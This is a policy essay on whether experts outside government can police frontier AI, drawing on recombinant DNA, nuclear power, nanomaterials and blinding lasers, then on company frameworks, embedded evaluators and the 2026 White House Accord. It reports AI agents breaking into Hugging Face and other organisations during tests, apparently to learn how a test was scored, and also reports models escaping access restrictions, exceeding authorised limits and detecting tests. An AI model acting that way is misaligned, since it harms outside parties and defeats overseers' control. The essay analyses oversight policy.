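Research may produce a good safeguard, but someone has to make sure companies use it. People who consider AGI too speculative to regulate usually want experts outside government to do this. Biologists, nuclear utilities and makers of nanomaterials have each tried to manage their own risks, with very different results. In each case, the result depended heavily on what a public authority was doing at the time.

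### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different sources in a test tube, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. Some people feared that putting disease-causing genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, could turn it into a carrier of cancer, as The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recounts. Nobody knew how likely this was, and the experiments that might have answered the question could have been dangerous too.

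In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments until scientists had assessed the risks. Researchers widely observed the pause. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, but that researchers should continue to put off the most dangerous ones.

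The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. Laboratories it funded had to follow them. An NIH committee revised the guidelines as evidence accumulated. The agency began relaxing them in the late 1970s, by which time the feared diseases had not appeared.

Scientists therefore relied on voluntary restraint alone for less than two years. Several things made this restraint easier. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders knew one another. A researcher who paused might lose the credit for a discovery, but there was hardly any industry yet that could lose sales. Biologists also had reason to worry that legislators would step in if they did nothing. Grace considers this among other circumstances in a study of the conference.

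The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who points out that the scientists at Asilomar had academic research in mind. Standards for industry came later in the 1970s, first in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where politicians and residents wanted local biotechnology firms to be good neighbours. Scheffler finds that these local rules also helped the firms by making clear what they could do.

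Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists can govern themselves than those who cite it as proof often suggest. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that later events, including safety failures at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to suggest that they cannot. It still considers self-regulation feasible because of the first NIH guidelines, but a funding agency backed those guidelines. The conference also had a narrow purpose, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as managing the risk that researchers would create harmful pathogens unintentionally, so it is poor evidence about how well scientists can prevent deliberate misuse. And because the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, nobody learned whether the precautions would have contained a serious one.

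### Nuclear power

American nuclear utilities began policing one another only after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission concluded that utilities had to do more than comply with regulations, and urged them to adopt and enforce higher standards of their own. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

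GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the system worked. INPO set broader and more demanding objectives than the law did, and let each utility decide how to meet them. Its inspectors evaluated each plant about every 17 months. INPO also analysed faults and accidents, and warned all its members about any that could happen at other plants. It had no legal authority, so it relied on pressure from other utilities to make a weak performer improve.

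Utilities had a strong reason to apply that pressure. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry recognised that each utility's actions affected all the others. An accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power. It could also cost the owners of other reactors money, because the Price-Anderson Act requires them to contribute if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO has done far more for safety than the government regulator, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". He says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

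A simplified example shows why sharing accident costs makes companies want to inspect their rivals. Suppose each of ten companies has a 1 per cent chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion, and all ten split the bill equally. Each accident costs every company $1 billion. If inspections halve the chance of an accident at one rival, they save each of the other companies an average of 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year. If they do the same at all nine rivals, a company saves an average of $45 million a year. If each company paid only for its own accidents, it would save nothing by inspecting its rivals, and might win customers from a rival that had an accident.

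INPO supplemented public regulation but never replaced it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed plants, inspected them and fined companies that broke its rules. GAO found no evidence that the NRC substituted INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO restates that the Commission is legally responsible for licensing and regulation.

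Even so, private inspection led the regulator to do less. In 1981 NRC teams made ten special inspections of how plants were managed. The Commission then cut these to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public, so the public heard less about possible safety problems. INPO argued, reasonably, that utilities would be less candid if its reports were published, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether private inspectors are being too lenient.

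INPO's results look good. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and the country has had no comparable accident since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation often paid for itself. Nobody can fully separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's, though NRC chair Ho Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

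Of nine new companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Others may join, since many are years from generating electricity and INPO was in talks with about a dozen more reactor companies. But an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC also planned to reduce plant inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture strong. If newcomers stay out of INPO while the NRC inspects less, they will face less scrutiny from both.

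### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, far smaller than a human cell. Manufacturers use them in paints, electronics, clothing and many other products because tiny particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. For the same reason, they can carry different risks. According to a 2010 GAO review, studies in mice and rats suggest that the surface area of inhaled particles predicts harm better than their mass.

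In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, imported, processed or used. It wanted whatever they already knew about properties, exposure and hazards. In a second part of the programme, it invited them to pay for new safety tests. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

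EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) says that 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials by the six-month deadline. By December, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help with new tests. EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Very few reports included toxicity studies. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in just over two years.

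The 90 per cent figure is rough because EPA compared the reports with two public databases of materials and products that included foreign suppliers and some products outside the agency's remit. EPA considered the programme a success because it had learned a good deal about what companies were making and how they handled it. But it concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

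EPA (2017) said it made reporting compulsory because of the missing information. The agency published the rule nine years after starting the voluntary programme. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017), a campaign group, blamed industry and other parts of the federal government for opposing the rule at every step. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) required companies to report once on each distinct form of a material, but it did not require new tests and exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million. The rule took effect in August 2017, as the law firm Wiley noted in *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (2018).

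Compulsory reporting did not produce much information either. EPA had expected the rule to take industry about 40,100 hours a year after the first year. EPA's 2024 *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* put the figure at 959 hours. Only 37 companies had reported since 2017. The shortfall may be partly due to exemptions, companies ignoring the rule, or an original estimate that was far too high. A legal duty to report can achieve little if it covers few companies or nobody enforces it.

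A different legal duty worked better. American law already required companies to notify EPA before manufacturing a chemical not on an official list. By 2024, EPA had identified more than 275 nanomaterials among these notices. It could also attach conditions before production began, such as limits on use, protective equipment for workers or new tests. But this duty also had a gap. EPA defined a chemical by its molecular identity, so nanoscale titanium dioxide counted as an existing chemical even though its size might make it more dangerous. An AI law could leave a similar gap if it defined dangerous models by the computation used to train them.

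### Blinding lasers

The international ban on blinding lasers shows that lawmakers can write sensible rules for a technology before they see it in use, which people who want regulation to wait often assume is impossible. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Red Cross later brought together laser specialists, doctors and psychiatrists to study what such weapons would do to people. Governments adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, as Doswald-Beck (1996) records in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

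The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits countries from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It also requires them to take precautions when using other military lasers, but treats accidental blinding separately. The treaty came into force in July 1998. The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces a Red Cross statement that described the treaty as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield.

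That claim may be slightly too strong. During the negotiations, Inter Press Service mentioned unconfirmed reports that armies had used lasers in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) more cautiously describes the ban as coming before "widescale deployment". Either way, governments agreed to the ban before large numbers of soldiers had been blinded.

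The same conference also tried to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies had used for decades. SIPRI, a research institute on conflict and arms, reports that it failed to finish that task. This fits the idea that a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it. But landmines were also cheap and militarily useful, so timing was not the only difference.

The laser ban shows that governments can make law early, but not that doing so would be as easy for AI. Governments could describe the forbidden weapon in one sentence because it had a single, recognisable purpose. They also lost little by giving it up, since they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, and the abilities that make it dangerous often make it valuable too. The closest equivalent would be a ban on systems built specifically to cause harm, such as a model trained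 to design pathogens. Such a ban would not cover a general model that acquired the same skill by accident.

### The conditions for self-regulation, applied to AI

Four conditions seem to have mattered when experts tried to police themselves. The table compares these conditions with frontier AI's position in late 2026.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Nanomaterials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
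| Few actors | A small number of specialist laboratories | 27 INPO members in one official count | Companies in many industries | A handful of leading developers, but many users of open models |
| Shared norms | Common training, journals and funders | Common objectives for running a plant | Little agreement on what to test | Broad support for testing, but not for slowing down |
| Weak commercial pressure | Yes, at first | No, but one company's accident hurt the others | No | No |
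| Credible public backstop | NIH could withhold grants | The NRC could fine companies and withhold licences | Strong for new chemicals, distant for others | Officials can intervene, but without published rules |

Nuclear power shows that self-regulation can survive strong commercial pressure if safety failures are expensive for everyone. The public backstop looks harder to do without, since both successes had one. EPA could in theory have required reports on existing nanomaterials from the start, but companies that ignored the voluntary programme faced no compulsory rule for nine years. With so few cases, this comparison is suggestive at best.

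Of the conditions for self-regulation, AI best meets the need for a small number of actors. The most advanced closed models come from fewer companies than INPO had members, so their leaders could agree on common rules quickly. But more actors will gain any given ability as training gets cheaper, and because people can download open models. The leading companies also include Chinese ones, whereas INPO's plants were all American and answered to the same regulator.

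Norms among AI experts are weaker than their broad support for testing and outside audits suggests. Nuclear operators agreed on the need for inspections and largely agreed on what a well-run plant looked like, so an inspector could tell a manager what to fix. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on what a safe model looks like, and UK AISI has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify that a model is safe. An inspector from a rival AI company could check whether a developer had followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures were good enough.

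Commercial pressure is the most serious obstacle to self-regulation in AI. A biologist who paused research in 1974 risked losing a few months' work, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to competitors. Several industry leaders supported calls for slower development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that they see a shared danger. But a company can agree that everyone should slow down and still be unwilling to go first. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents. Such a law would give them a reason to watch one another, though it would work only for accidents the companies could afford.

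The government can intervene if AI companies fail to regulate themselves, but companies can't easily predict how officials will use that power. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic's models without publishing the standard it was applying. Research grants give the government little leverage because they are tiny compared with private investment and AI companies don't depend on them the way university laboratories depended on the NIH. The companies' own commitments and the auditors they choose therefore have to provide most of the oversight that the NRC's inspectors provided for nuclear power.

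### How the comparisons could mislead

AI changes much faster than nuclear plants do. In the 17 months between two INPO visits, the time horizons METR measures would grow more than fivefold, even at the slower doubling time of seven months. Inspectors who returned on the nuclear schedule would find models very different from the ones they had approved. Models can also sometimes detect tests, so a good inspection may reveal less about a model than about a reactor.

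Mistakes are also harder to reverse with AI. A regulator can shut down a dangerous reactor, and a biologist can destroy a sample that has not escaped, but nobody can retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Asilomar and INPO dealt mainly with accidents, but AI developers also have to consider criminals and hostile governments that want to misuse their products. A professional code does little to restrain people outside the profession.

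Other differences make AI easier to supervise. Companies can record everything a model does in a test, copy the model exactly and repeat the test thousands of times, none of which is possible with a nuclear plant. AI companies can also learn from INPO's peer inspections, since INPO has already worked through problems such as how to share warnings between competitors.

The nuclear utilities built their system after an accident that frightened them but left the industry intact. AI companies may do the same if their first major accident is of that size, and the attack on Hugging Face could be the event that persuades them. This is a reasonable hope for people who expect AI to cause serious but limited harm, but not for those who fear that a system could permanently escape human control, because there might be no chance to set up better inspections afterwards.

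## How AI companies and independent experts have policed themselves

AI companies have written their own safety rules since 2023, and in autumn 2026 some began letting outside experts check their work from inside the company. The Trump administration relies mainly on this arrangement instead of regulation. Its record so far is the most direct evidence on whether governments can leave advanced AI to experts outside government.

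### Why private experts might do better than officials

The people who train a frontier model usually know more about it than any official does, but outside specialists can add to that knowledge. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these specialists know particular fields well and think of new ways to probe a system.

Private groups can also raise money without waiting for Congress. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That is seven times CAISI's annual budget. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, but it can probably compete for researchers whom government salaries would not attract.

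Private arrangements can start quickly. On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and a METR team had begun by 15 October. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, was still under revision in December.

A private evaluator can in principle work with any developer, in any country, that lets it in, whereas a government agency depends on relations between governments. The White House blocked UK AISI's early access to American models until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Private experts are also further from politics. CAISI lost a director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, whereas no White House official can dismiss the head of METR. But politicians can attack a private group's reputation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture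 for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would leave safety to each company. He advises companies not to release a product unless they are confident it is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns*. This advice does not cover harm done before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

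Private expertise also has gaps. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the US government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A private tester may get a model to describe a weapon without knowing which details are dangerous.

### Company frameworks and outside evaluators

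Most leading developers have a safety framework built on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and other companies followed. Each company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, uses the results to assign it a risk level, and promises to withhold it until the safeguards for that level are in place. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

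A company with such a framework decides in advance how it will respond at each capability level, but it also sets the levels, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules.

Outside evaluators can check some of this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that leading AI companies set up, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's work from those that use independent methods. To confirm a company's test of a model's hacking ability, an evaluator would check whether the company ran the test properly and drew a reasonable conclusion. An evaluator using independent methods would design a different test, which might reveal an ability that the company's method missed.

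Neither kind can guarantee safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents. The Hugging Face attack involved such a group, so this weakness affects one of the main dangers evaluators now have to assess.

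### Private regulators with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes a four-step design that gives government a larger role.

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one to hire.
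4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of making AI safe, and could change their methods without new legislation. But they might also compete by being lenient. Suppose leniency would bring a regulator an extra $20 million a year in fees, and its licence is worth $100 million. The regulator gains from being lenient unless the chance of losing its licence as a result is above 20 per cent a year. Officials can create that risk only if they can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. Governments would therefore still need some experts, though fewer than if they regulated AI directly.

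Rare disasters are also hard to regulate by outcome. A decade without a catastrophe is 99 per cent likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and still about 90 per cent likely if it is 1 in 100. Officials could not use a clean record to tell these risks apart, so they would have to examine the regulator's methods.

The independent verification organisations in recent American bills resemble these private regulators. Fathom, a policy non-profit, introduced its version in June 2025 and later helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators dependent on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

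California has adopted a weaker version. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state credential for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

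The two laws regulate auditors but do not require AI companies to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company sued over harm from its model can point to an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. How much this will encourage audits depends on the weight courts give them.

The rules for auditors are stricter. From January 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They can't review their own earlier work or have a financial or business interest likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. State-credentialed organisations must send a state agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising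 their methods and any funding that bears on their independence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bills, which shows some willingness to accept outside checks, though the bills were easy to support because they left the companies free to refuse an audit. Nine days after signing them, Newsom asked experts whether verification organisations should work inside frontier developers and check their safety frameworks, so the state may later require more of them.

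### Whether companies have kept their promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies signed later.

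*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses little about how would also score badly, so the study is better evidence about openness than about security, though outsiders can't credit a company for precautions they have no way to check.

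At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks below a stated threshold. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared 12 of the resulting frameworks with risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Most companies had not specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, although this was an important part of the Seoul promise. The study graded written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

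AI companies can revise their safety commitments before they come due, as Anthropic did. In 2023 the company said that by the time a model reached the third level of danger in its framework, it would define the fourth, including the tests that would warn of it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in 2025, Obsolete found that the company's current policy contained general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. It had disclosed the change, but mainly in a marked-up document linked from its website.

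Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is defensible if a pause by one careful company would only let less careful ones take the lead. But the pledge was meant to make safety independent of competition, and the new policy drops the commitment to pause when competition is strongest.

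### Who found the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face attack, Anadolu Agency's coverage of Anthropic's disclosure, and OpenAI (2026) on incidents at its testing partners.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time to disclosure | What outside experts added |
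|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later | Detailed reports came on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack | METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that began in April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | At least three months after the earliest tests | METR opened an investigation afterwards |
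| OpenAI's models went beyond the boundaries of outside tests | Two testing partners identified the incidents | OpenAI published a notice on 4 August | The testers found the problem themselves |

Outside experts were most useful after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor, and METR says it accepted no payment. They reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. The public learned about the agents' coordination and apparent motive from people OpenAI didn't employ. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so the first public warning didn't come from OpenAI's monitoring or its evaluators.

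Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in in September, and Meta also reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents companies later admitted.

Probably no American law clearly required these disclosures. California already requires certain developers to report specified critical incidents, but in September Newsom asked experts whether to extend this requirement to cases where people lose control of a model, which suggests that it did not clearly cover them. The companies therefore had considerable freedom over when to disclose and how much to say.

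Companies' voluntary disclosures may have left a lot out. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as losing control. But if the figure is even roughly right, voluntary disclosure gave the public a very incomplete picture.

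Experts also disagree about what the incidents mean. In October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, didn't sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat to humanity. Even if he is right, someone still has to make sure the engineering improves, and poor containment is the kind of problem that inspectors can find and companies can fix.

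### When companies slowed down voluntarily

AI companies have also stopped work when no law required it. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

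The strongest evidence for self-regulation is that OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, a major product because of its own safety tests. That decision counts against the claim that AI companies will always put sales first.

The pauses are weaker evidence, because most followed incidents and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A pause of a few weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than one that lasts until researchers solve a hard safety problem. Nobody yet knows whether a company would accept a long delay while its rivals kept going.

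In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes that they did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so even the companies that might police themselves have asked for government help with this problem.

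Competition law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together, because an agreement among rivals to delay products can look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A government that wants companies to agree on safety limits may have to give them legal permission, even if it does not regulate them in any other way.

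### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks in one page of commitments.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
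3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible because if engineers ignore a problem, an auditor can take it to directors with the authority to overrule them. In principle, the structure covers training as well as release, unlike Huang's advice.

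But the companies committed only to having these checks, not to a level of safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do too little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation presents third-party audits as a simple obligation without stating the prerequisites they depend on.

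Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim that it deceived customers. Apart from that, it would mainly risk harming its reputation and its relations with the White House.

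Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should have. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

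The Force has since set deadlines for the Accord. Reuters reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But a company can meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, and it will take much longer to learn whether the auditor found anything or the company acted on it.

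### Who pays the auditors

Outside auditors are useful only if they can report bad news without suffering for it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. An auditor with only two or three possible clients has reason to worry about losing one.

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators. In September it hired the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no established funding system. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*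 (2026) that the same announcement described pooled or government funding as better in the long term.

Accenture also had business ties to Anthropic before the deal, as the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September arguing that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier company, should not be owned or governed by one, and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first test. It may still do good technical work, but people outside Anthropic have less reason to trust a favourable report from Accenture than the same report from METR.

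An audit can be useful even when the company being audited pays for it. Companies pay the accountants who check their finances, and investors still use the results. But accountants follow common standards and can lose their licences. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Who chooses the evaluators and sees the findings

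Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. The table compares four of the arrangements.

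| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
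| Apollo Research at OpenAI | A team of six for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

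METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest for the public. METR's team can investigate much as an employee would, and readers will know when METR thinks Anthropic has hidden too much. Anthropic also tells its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's, but OpenAI's agreements fall short of that. The four evaluators can't read the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules isn't the main job of any of them. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but the first phase covers only one large training run. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo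 about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Goodfire's role looks closer to consulting. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. This may make the models safer, but it isn't an audit the public can rely on.

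In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, who often depend on staff to tell them where to look.

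The companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A public account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and details of training are valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep private access as a way round this problem, because evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The public can't check those conclusions directly and has to trust the evaluator, so rules about who can hire, pay and dismiss evaluators become more important.

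Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is legal power. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their access, and the regulator behind them can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning but can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

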